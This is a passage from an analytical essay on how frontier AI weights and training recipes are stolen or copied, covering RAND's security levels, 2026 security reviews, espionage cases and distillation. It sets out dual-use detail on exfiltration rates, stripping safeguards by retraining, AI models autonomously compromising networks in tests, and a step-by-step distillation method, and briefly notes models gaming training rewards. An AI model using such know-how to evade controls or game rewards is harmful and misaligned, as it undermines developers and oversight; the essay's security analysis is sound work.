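RAND names only two other things a thief needs to use stolen weights: computing power to run the model, and the architecture, which the thief might be able to work out from the structure of the weights. The developer's costs were much higher. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

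Adapting the model is cheap too. Further training, for example on military manuals, costs a small fraction of what the original training cost. Further training can also remove the safeguards built into the weights.

Other safeguards are outside the weights, in separate programs called classifiers that check questions and answers and block some of them. Anthropic, an American company, sells the same weights under two names: Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, for invited organisations only. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document, the difference is that Fable 5's classifiers block more. Someone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would therefore also have those of Mythos 5.

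Gaining unauthorised access to a model is much less serious than stealing its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key to several of its models, including the powerful Mythos Preview, which they had been able to access for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. No developer can contain a stolen copy on someone else's computers, or even see what the thief is asking it.

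Stolen weights come without the training recipe, so the thief is in much the same position as someone who legally downloads an open-weight model.

### Copying and running a large model

Suppose a closed model has a trillion weights and each takes up two bytes. The file is then 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection of 1 gigabit per second would transfer it in about four and a half hours, and one of 10 gigabits per second would take about 27 minutes. Storing each weight in one byte would halve these times but somewhat reduce the model's quality.

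Two terabytes is a lot of data compared with a model's normal output. Suppose that 16 chips run one copy and together produce 5,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, each about four bytes of text, for a total of 20 kilobytes a second. If the equipment limited all outgoing data to that rate, copying the weights would take 100 million seconds, or more than three years. RAND includes hardware limits on the output rate in its two highest security levels, but the experts it consulted argued heatedly about them. Some thought the limits extremely useful, while others thought they would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

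The model in the example needs 16 chips because of memory. If each chip has 200 gigabytes, the weights fill ten chips and the other six hold the conversations in progress. If every user receives 50 tokens a second, much faster than anyone reads, one copy of the model serves a hundred users at once. A spy agency with 300 analysts or automated hacking agents could manage with three copies on 48 chips. A company with a million simultaneous users would need 10,000 copies on 160,000 chips.

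RAND estimated that running a model of GPT-4's generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, serving a hundred users around the clock for a year would cost under 800,000 dollars, about 1 per cent of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train.

A shortage of chips would therefore hardly stop a government from using stolen weights for espionage or weapons research, but it could stop a company from building a mass-market service on them. A large service would also be easier to find. NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which matters for legal measures such as take-down requests. A government with its own data centre could ignore such requests.

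### RAND's scale

In 2024, some AI developers' safety policies named the attackers that a model's protection should withstand but did not specify what protection this required. To fill this gap, RAND interviewed 32 people from AI companies, the security industry and government, and divided attacks into five classes according to the skill and resources behind them. It also defined five security levels, each describing the protection a system needs against the corresponding class.

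| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Some of the protection RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls, more than one proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Central storage, a restricted interface to the weights, two independent layers of security |
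| SL4 | Routine operations of leading state groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND words its definition of the highest security level, SL5, more cautiously than the others. A system at one of the four lower levels "can likely thwart" the attackers that level is meant to stop, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. In 2024 RAND thought no one could yet reach SL5, partly because developers would first need new equipment.

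The study lists 38 kinds of attack in nine categories. Four categories mostly concern ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, misusing passwords and other credentials, defeating the access controls, and bypassing them, perhaps by reaching a less protected copy. Three more cover eavesdropping or reaching isolated networks, entering buildings, and working through suppliers. Another covers attacks specific to AI, such as distillation. The last is human intelligence, such as bribing an employee or placing a candidate in a job, and would include most of the HVA's technology espionage.

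A strong defence against one kind of attack does not make up for a weak defence against another. If a company guards its own network perfectly but leaves a copy of the weights with a careless partner, a thief can steal that copy instead. RAND therefore looked separately at training, research, internal use, the public service and copies on other organisations' premises. A single grade for the whole company would hide any differences between these areas.

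The scale rests on expert judgement rather than a count of break-ins. RAND's experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed about the last two. Some thought the measures for SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

In a later RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the method to training recipes, with 44 kinds of attack and a separate five-level scale. In another, researchers examined how nuclear, chemical and health-care regulators get companies to meet security standards. They concluded that a working system needs capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement.

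### Protection in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report independently. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the grade applies to the companies and not to particular models.

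Anthropic disputed the description of the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to the exact grade. An outsider can hardly tell how quickly a company's staff would notice unusual traffic or how many people can reach the weights, so the true level could be higher or lower than the reviews suggest.

The objection matters less for the threat from states, because even a full SL3 is not meant to stop them. In its August risk report, Anthropic says its protections, called ASL-3 on the company's separate scale, cover criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several software flaws nobody else knows about. It adds that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the higher standard of protecting against these attackers.

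Anthropic has defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The HVA's best sources had this kind of access to technical drawings. A foreign service that recruited or placed such an employee would be using an old and well-tested method that Anthropic does not claim it can stop.

The accounts of the reviews don't include a grade for Google. Anthropic's remark about frontier developers would apply to Google and OpenAI too, but a company's opinion of its rivals' security is weaker evidence than an admission about its own.

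The August report lists ten protections for the weights, including limits on outgoing data, a requirement that two people approve access, a list of permitted programs, and hourly identity checks for the most powerful cloud accounts. The public version leaves out caveats on six of the ten and does not identify the six. There are good reasons not to publish a list of weak points, but without the caveats readers cannot use the report to settle the dispute over the grade.

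Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder. It keeps adding data centres from providers whose security varies, and it thinks attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive if Anthropic's other safeguards, such as stricter checks on customers and obstacles to distillation, make it harder to exploit a model through its answers.

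Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that the developers could do more and "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen wants the government to give them classified threat assessments and specialist advice, according to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. The two proposals complement each other, because a requirement to withstand attacks by states would achieve little if the companies did not know what those states could do. The argument over RAND's access also shows why any requirement would have to include verification.

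### What the lack of a confirmed theft can show

A year after the period that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covered, there is still no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. The accounts from December 2026 describe only companies' vulnerability to theft.

Weights have leaked in other ways. RAND counts one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites a model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. People learned of these leaks because copies circulated online, but a spy agency would have no reason to publish its copy.

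Suppose someone believes there is a 30 per cent chance that a state has stolen such weights. If one in ten such thefts would be public by now, the lack of any report should lower that estimate only to 28 per cent. If eight in ten would be public, the estimate should fall to 8 per cent. RAND's interviews support a figure closer to one in ten. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most skilled intruders of this type go undiscovered for years. The HVA's history also supports a low figure, since many of its Western sources were still undiscovered when the GDR ended.

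The lack of reports is better evidence against conspicuous uses of stolen weights. If a criminal group had demanded a ransom, or a company had launched a large service using a stolen model, someone would probably have noticed.

Distillation also provides indirect evidence. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories of distilling its models since February 2026. A laboratory with a copy of the weights would have little need to collect the model's answers through customer accounts, so these seven probably did not have the weights. But a government might have them and withhold them from its companies to keep the theft secret.

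### Cheaper break-ins

RAND's five classes date from 2024, when a sophisticated attack still needed sophisticated attackers. AI models can now do part of their work.

On 1 December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The two OpenAI models had compromised AISI's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. AISI had hardened the network and planted no way in, and both models did original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. No model had beaten even AISI's small, weakly defended test network until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April.

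The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no one was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI says its simulated networks lack active defenders and defensive tools, and that models are not penalized for setting off alarms. At a real AI developer, an intruder who set off an alarm could lose his access. The 168 dollars is therefore the price of one attempt under favorable conditions and does not show what stealing weights would cost.

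Tests on real products also show a large improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gave models challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 per cent of the easy challenges and GPT-6 Astra 63 per cent. On the hard ones, the rate rose from 17 to 39 per cent. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". (Both did slightly better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty.)

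Real attackers are using AI too. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organisations, sometimes successfully. The company was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. In a later case that CyberScoop describes, criminals used a single token stolen from a developer to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

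AI companies are targets as well. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, used Claude to help them break into OpenAI (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). They meant no harm and were taking part in a bug-hunting programme (Rao, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, 2026). Stealing weights would be harder, since a well-run company puts further barriers between them and its other systems. But the case suggests that a handful of people with a commercial AI model can get past the first barriers.

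AI probably helps weaker attackers most. RAND gives $500,000 as an illustrative estimate of the cost to buy or develop one serious flaw in the Chrome browser. Leading states pay less per operation because they already have the staff and can use the same flaw repeatedly. A criminal group without those resources has more to gain from a model that finds flaws cheaply.

RAND defines each security level by the attackers a system can withstand, but it chose the protective measures for each level with the attackers of 2024 in mind. If criminals with AI agents can do what only state groups could do in 2024, a company might adopt every measure on the SL3 list and still not be safe from criminals.

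AISI measures how long a human expert would need for the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete reliably. In February 2026 it estimated that this time had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would grow about 34-fold in two years. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, newer models have exceeded this trend.

Even SL5, the top level of RAND's scale, may not be safe. Its benchmark includes protection equivalent to that for top-secret government information. In June 2026 a US official confirmed that a Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing that the model broke into almost all of these systems,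 "not in weeks but in hours". He attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency. The agency declined to comment.

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. More than a hundred cybersecurity experts and executives made this argument in a letter to the US government, which had restricted Anthropic's newest models. Defenders can also examine their own systems freely. But they have to find and repair every serious flaw, including those in their suppliers' products, while an intruder needs only enough flaws to reach the weights.

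Stolen weights would make later thefts easier. AISI switched off GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards, which OpenAI's customers cannot do. A government that had the weights could also switch them off, and could then use the model to help it steal from the next developer.

### How long stolen weights stay valuable

AI models age more like memory chips than like the IBM 360. Stolen weights lose much of their value once anyone can download an equally good model.

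Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). AISI had measured a cybersecurity lag of six to ten months in 2025 and a smaller one in early 2026, but warned that open-weight models might not repeat the latest jumps.

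If these lags stay the same, a simple formula gives the time during which stolen weights are better than anything free:

V = L + H − D

- V is the number of months of advantage that remain once the thief has the model running.
- L is the lag of open-weight models behind the best public closed model.
- H is how far the stolen model is ahead of the best public closed model at the time of the theft. It is negative for an older model.
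- D is the time the thief needs to get the model running.

The table assumes that D is two weeks, or half a month.

| Stolen model | Advantage in general use (L = 3) | Advantage in cybersecurity (L = 6 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Public model, three months behind the best (H = −3) | None | 2.5 to 3.5 months |
| Best public model (H = 0) | 2.5 months | 5.5 to 6.5 months |
| Internal model, one month ahead (H = 1) | 3.5 months | 6.5 to 7.5 months |
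| Internal model, six months ahead (H = 6) | 8.5 months | 11.5 to 12.5 months |

The last two rows depend on how far developers' internal models are ahead of their public ones, which outsiders know little about. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. It did not give the gap in months, and the six months in the table is only an assumption.

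SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had developed an unreleased model, "Model 2", that was more capable than Mythos 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the same disclosure, thezvi (2026) calculates that Model 2 was only about a month ahead on a general index, but suspects that this estimate is too low. Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. The index may therefore understate the model's value to a thief who wants to do AI research.

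A rival can usually buy access to a public closed model or distil it, so the main benefit of stealing its weights is avoiding safeguards and monitoring. Internal models have no outside customers, so if developers keep more of their best models internal, as some of their employees propose, theft becomes the only way for a rival to use them.

The table leaves out what a thief achieves with the model before it is out of date. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (December 2026) reported that unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems behind online encryption. According to the National Security Agency, foreign governments are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. If a stolen model helped one of them find such a weakness, that government could keep reading the stored messages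 long after the model was obsolete.

The distinction between weights and recipe could also matter less if the stolen model is good at AI research. The thief could use the model to try to find out how the developer made it, or to design a successor, but would still need chips to train one. For a country that already has its own AI developers, this research could be worth more than a few months' use of a better model.

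The advantage is smaller for a thief who already has good models, since he gains only the difference between those and the stolen one. A Chinese laboratory that could train something like Kimi K3.1 Pro would start about three months behind the best public models, so it would gain about three months by stealing one. A country with no AI industry would gain about the same, because it could already download Kimi for free.

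How long a thief stays near the frontier also depends on how soon the developer trains a better model. EconoTimes reported on 4 December that Anthropic would not begin its next large pretraining run, the main stage of training, before January 2027. Such a delay would keep stolen weights close to Anthropic's best model for longer. It would not stop open-weight models from catching up with the stolen model, unless open-weight developers depend on distilling new closed models.

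## Leaks of training recipes through staff, files and hiring

Stolen weights lose much of their value within months, but a stolen training recipe can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. In the best-documented theft of this kind, Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026, took only part of a recipe.

### What a recipe consists of

| Part | What it covers | Where the knowledge mostly is |
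|---|---|---|
| Data selection | What to train on, in what proportions, and what to throw out | Documents and filtering code, with much of the judgement in people's heads |
| Architecture | The layout of the calculation | A short document or a few hundred lines of code |
| Optimiser settings | How strongly to adjust the weights at each stage | A short settings file, plus rules of thumb for larger models |
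| Reinforcement learning environments | Practice tasks with automatic scoring | Code |
| Infrastructure code | How thousands of chips share the work and recover from breakdowns | A large body of code, and the engineers who maintain it |
| Records of failures | Which ideas did not work, and at what size of model | Partly logs and messages, largely people's heads |

Architecture is the easiest part of a training recipe to steal. Data selection is also easy to describe, but the data itself is bulky. At four bytes per token, 20 trillion tokens take up 80 terabytes, forty times as much as a model with a trillion two-byte weights. A connection of 10 gigabits per second would still transfer all of it in about 18 hours.

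The optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. Its most important setting, the learning rate, controls the size of each adjustment. Too high a rate can ruin a run, and too low a rate wastes computing power. The settings for one model are only a list of numbers, but the best values change as models grow, so a rival planning a bigger model needs the developer's rule for changing them. That rule may be written in a report or may just be a habit of a few experienced people.

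In reinforcement learning, a model practises on tasks set up in environments, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns good scores. An environment might consist of a faulty program and the tests that a repair has to pass. A stolen environment works as well as the original, and the thief can use it on his own model straight away. But models sometimes find ways to score well without doing the task, and the thief's engineers won't learn to spot this from the code alone.

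Knowing which ideas failed can save a rival a lot of work. Suppose a team tests forty changes before a large training run, each test uses half a per cent as much compute as the run, and five of the changes help. Together the tests use a fifth of the compute of a full run. A rival who learns which five helped can skip most of that testing. This knowledge can leak without anyone copying a file. An engineer who mentions over lunch that his team tried an idea and dropped it may save the listener weeks of work.

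### Why a recipe outlasts a model

Suppose a rival has 20,000 chips and obtains methods that reach the same quality with 40 per cent of the computing power, a 2.5-fold efficiency gain. A model that used to take 90 days to train now takes 36. Alternatively, the rival can train for the full 90 days and get a model that would previously have required 50,000 chips. Later training runs benefit in the same way.

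Gains from different methods also multiply. Three methods that save factors of 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 together save a factor of about 2.7, provided they don't interfere with one another. The rival can add gains from its own discoveries.

The advantage lasts until the rival would have had the methods anyway, so the value of a stolen recipe depends heavily on how fast methods spread without theft. If the rival would have needed six months, the theft was worth 30,000 extra chips for half a year, or about $260 million at an assumed rent of two dollars per chip per hour. If the rival would have needed two months, the theft was worth less than $90 million.

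In practice, the gains from a leaked training recipe vary by method. Some methods help only models above a certain size, or rely on a feature of one make of chip. Settings tuned for a single model go out of date when that model does, but a good way of filtering data could stay useful for years.

### The Ding case

Ding joined Google in 2019. According to the trial evidence summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand confidential pages to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. Around June 2022 he was in talks to become chief technology officer of a young Chinese technology company. By early 2023 he was founding his own company in China. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

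Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) names the first company as Rongshu and Ding's own company as Zhisuan, which proposed to train large AI models. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000.

The files described Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Nearly all of this belongs under infrastructure in the table above. The department's list does not include data selection, optimiser settings or reinforcement learning environments. Anyone using the chip and network-card designs would also have needed a manufacturer, so the designs are more like the chip documents East Germany obtained than like software.

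Ding told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also said he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*. This was a sales pitch, but it suggests that he expected investors to pay for his expertise as well as the design.

A grand jury indicted him in March 2024, and a new indictment in February 2025 added charges of economic espionage. On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury took three hours to convict him on all fourteen counts, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported. Seven counts were for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage.

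On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's economic espionage convictions, ruling that the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him saying that the evidence merely suggested an "intent to make money off the Chinese government". Chhabria upheld the seven convictions for theft of trade secrets. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that prosecutors must show a connection to a foreign state to prove economic espionage, but not to prove theft of trade secrets.

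On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay a fine and almost $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the fine at $2,500, while Business Today puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, reports that the sanctions covered five Chinese entities.

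The court has therefore upheld a theft case against a man who wanted to start a company. The HVA worked from numbered requests, but no evidence at the trial showed that anyone in the Chinese government had ordered these files. The ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Even so, Ding was still working at Google nineteen months after his first upload. Google eventually detected and reported the copying, but a disciplined intelligence service could probably have done better than Ding.

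### A bugged conference room and the company lawsuits

The other cases rest on allegations. In the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer since July 2025, of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the complaint, OpenAI staff found the device on about 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper in a USB port behind a television. Its contents were encrypted. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there.

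The FBI arrested him on 9 October. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Wall Street Journal* report, he is charged only with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, and he pleaded not guilty on 6 November. Prosecutors say the Saudi government paid for one-way tickets for his wife and baby, and that a Saudi military official later rebooked them. The defence replies that the official is a relative by marriage and that the wife left because of a visa problem. Prosecutors also allege contact with the Saudi royal family, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

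On 24 November a judge granted him bail of $1 million, citing insufficient evidence that he had spied for Saudi Arabia, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

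Someone planted the recorder in a room where meetings often covered unpublished research, technical progress and priorities. A recording of researchers explaining why they had abandoned an approach could contain the part of a training recipe that is hardest to find in files.

The indictment in another criminal case, *United States of America v. Samaneh Ghandali* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), charges three people with conspiracy, twelve counts of theft or attempted theft of trade secrets, and obstruction. The case concerns Google, but the charges do not tie the secrets to AI training.

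Companies have also taken such disputes to the civil courts. In August 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued in the federal court for Northern California in a trade-secret dispute involving OpenAI (xAI, *Complaint*, 2025). Apple sued OpenAI in the same court on 10 July 2026, along with two individuals and io Products, a hardware company that OpenAI had bought from former Apple executives. Apple claims breach of contract as well as misuse of trade secrets (Apple, 2026).

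Apple claims that OpenAI told job candidates to bring blueprints and prototypes to interviews, and OpenAI has reportedly hired more than 400 former Apple employees, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* (Forlini, 2026) also lists alleged moles and data breaches. Apple's case concerns consumer devices, so it provides no evidence that a training recipe leaked, but using interviews to obtain secrets would work for recipes too. A company that did this could collect secrets even from candidates it never hired.

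Lawsuits between companies are a poor measure of how often recipes leak. A company has to notice a loss before it can sue, and it may prefer to keep quiet rather than describe its secrets to a court. It may also sue partly to discourage its staff from leaving. The number of lawsuits could therefore be lower or higher than the number of actual thefts.

### What witnesses told Congress

On 21 July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on new threats to the United States. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that former officials asked for more intelligence resources to protect AI companies. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that if you are China's Ministry of State Security, "you're looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said the long focus on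 terrorism had drawn resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies and researchers in American firms.

Ben Buchanan, President Biden's AI adviser, expected AI to change how counterintelligence services detect human spies. He also criticised the Trump administration for easing limits on chip exports to China. Seth Jones, a former official at US Special Operations Command, said many US states are poorly equipped to track Chinese spying.

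In Defense One's account, none of the witnesses described a case in which a foreign service had obtained a training recipe. The article itself cites the theft of data on military aircraft and the accusations that Chinese firms have distilled American models. The witnesses argued mainly from motive, saying that AI companies now hold what a foreign service would most want and that such services have stolen valuable technology before. This gives good reason to expect attempts but little idea of how many succeed.

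At a later hearing of the same committee, David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, did offer a case. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, he called Ding's theft a warning and asked what government and industry had changed because of it. He cited the jury's verdict of economic espionage, which no longer stands, so half of his example has lost its legal basis. His practical point still holds, because the security measures he wanted, such as checks on privileged access and undisclosed business ties, would apply equally to an engineer stealing for himself.

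Feith also compared AI companies with the Manhattan Project. Through its spies, the Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945. This recipe was extremely useful, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors and factories, and it did not test a copy of the bomb until August 1949.

### Lawful ways to the same knowledge

Much of what a thief might take from an AI developer reaches its rivals legally. Feith acknowledges that employees of these companies travel, change jobs, publish research and work with contractors.

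An engineer who changes employers may take his general skills with him, but not his former employer's files or specific secrets. California, where many of the leading developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. The boundary between skills and secrets is hard to police because a good engineer will not repeat mistakes he made at his last company. His new colleagues may notice that he avoids an approach and correctly infer that it doesn't work, even if he never explains why.

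Publication can give away a method entirely. Google researchers described the Transformer, the architecture behind most modern language models, in an open paper in 2017. Open-weight releases also reveal the architecture, since nobody can run a model without it. Developers often publish a technical report with the weights, but they are usually much vaguer about the training data.

Rivals also discover the same things independently, because they read the same papers and run into similar problems. US trade secret law permits both independent discovery and reverse engineering of a legally acquired product. From outside, it can be hard to tell independent discovery from a leak. If two companies announce the same improvement within weeks, one may have copied the other, both may have read the same paper, or an engineer may have moved between them.

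Reasoning models give a rough idea of how quickly a rival can catch up. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering, but it kept the details secret. Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with its weights and a paper on the training method. OpenAI had the advantage for longer than four months, because it had been working on its method for some time before the release.

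Sebastian Raschka's estimate that the best open-weight model was three months behind in December 2026 is broader, but it is no better a measure of how long a training method stays secret. It compares test scores, and a company can catch up in scores by using more chips, distilling a rival's model or finding a different method. It also starts from the day of release, so it leaves out any time when the developer used a method only internally.

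Both figures suggest that a recipe's advantage over rivals near the frontier usually lasts months rather than years, though neither measures how fast a single secret spreads, and some secrets may not spread at all. In the earlier example, this limits the value of the theft to hundreds of millions of dollars for a rival with 20,000 chips. A rival with ten times as many chips would gain ten times as much.

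### What the recipient still needs

A recipient needs chips above all. Feith said that the leading American AI chips were about five times as powerful as China's best. He also cited estimates from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei might produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. A recipe that was 2.5 times as efficient would make that capacity equivalent to 2.5 to 5 per cent of the American total, so if Huawei's chips were all China had, better methods alone would not make up the difference. Feith was arguing for tighter export controls, and the comparison leaves out the chips that Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle from abroad.

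Training a single model depends on how many chips one company can bring together, and a country with far fewer chips overall can still concentrate them. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) told another House committee in April that China was "a fast-following adversary in artificial intelligence". A fast follower is well placed to use a stolen recipe because it already has working training systems on which to test the new methods.

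The recipient can collect public text itself, but it cannot easily reproduce a developer's licensed data, records of customer use, or material that the developer paid specialists to write. Its engineers may have to rewrite much of the infrastructure code for other chips, and they then have to find out which parts of the recipe no longer work. A company without such engineers would get little from Ding's two thousand pages.

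### How close this comes to the Stasi's method

Leaks through staff, files and hiring resemble what the HVA did more closely than the other two routes to a closed developer's technology. The HVA's typical technology source was a middle-ranking engineer with everyday access to documents, and Ding fits that description, though he had no known spymaster. In both cases the recipient has to carry out a process with its own equipment, and the East German chip programme failed at that step.

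The equipment problem is easier to get around in AI. East Germany could not send its chip process to Toshiba and rent a production line there. Feith complained that a Chinese AI company can rent thousands of the same chips in a data centre abroad that nobody may legally ship to it. The leading Chinese developers are also months behind the frontier rather than six or more years, so they can test stolen methods against models of nearly the same quality. In Glitz and Meyersson's draft, the effect of each stolen item was strongest in the industries closest to the West, although that result rested on very little variation.

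People also move more freely between AI companies than they did between West and East Germany. An HVA source who fled to East Berlin lost the access that had made him useful, and while he stayed in the West, East German engineers could question him only through his case officer. An AI company can hire a rival's engineer and question him directly, though the law limits what he may answer. His knowledge then starts to go out of date because his former colleagues keep working. To learn what they discovered after he left, the company has to hire someone else or, like the HVA, have a source who stays in place.

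## Copying a closed model through its answers

A company can distil a closed model without an insider or a break-in, because it can buy the model's answers, often under a false name. In 2026 the US government and several American developers accused Chinese companies of doing this on a very large scale. The accusers have given much better evidence of how many answers the companies collected than of how much those answers helped them.

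### From questions to a new model

Suppose a company wants its model to become better at repairing faulty programs.

1. Choose the skill. The company gathers 100,000 faulty programs, each with tests that a correct repair must pass.
2. Collect answers. It asks the closed model for five repairs of each program. At 4,000 tokens per answer, this comes to 2 billion tokens. Fortune (2026) gives the price of Claude Fable's output in July as $50 per million tokens, so the answers would cost $100,000.
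3. Filter them. The company runs the tests and discards repairs that fail. If 60 per cent pass, 300,000 examples remain.
4. Train. It adjusts its own model's weights to make the remaining answers more probable.
5. Test. It tries the new model on programs it has not seen before, compares the results with the closed model's, and collects more answers where its own model is still weak.

The fourth step reduces this quantity, added up over all the examples:

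L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question, yₜ is the t-th token of the closed model's answer, and p is the probability the company's own model assigns to that token given the question and the earlier tokens. The better the company's model predicts the closed model's answers, the lower L is. Someone with stolen weights could also train on the probabilities the closed model assigned to every other possible token. A customer usually gets only the finished text, which contains less information.

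Filtering works well for programs and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. A legal memo has no such test, but the company can ask the closed model to grade attempts by the company's own model and use the grades as scores in reinforcement learning. The company's model is no longer imitating answers, but it still depends on the closed model's judgement. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts this as a form of distillation, along with using the closed model to clean training data.

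### Why reasoning is worth more than the answer

Current models usually work through a hard problem in writing, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. A rival with only the final answer can check whether its own model is right, but cannot see where that model went wrong.

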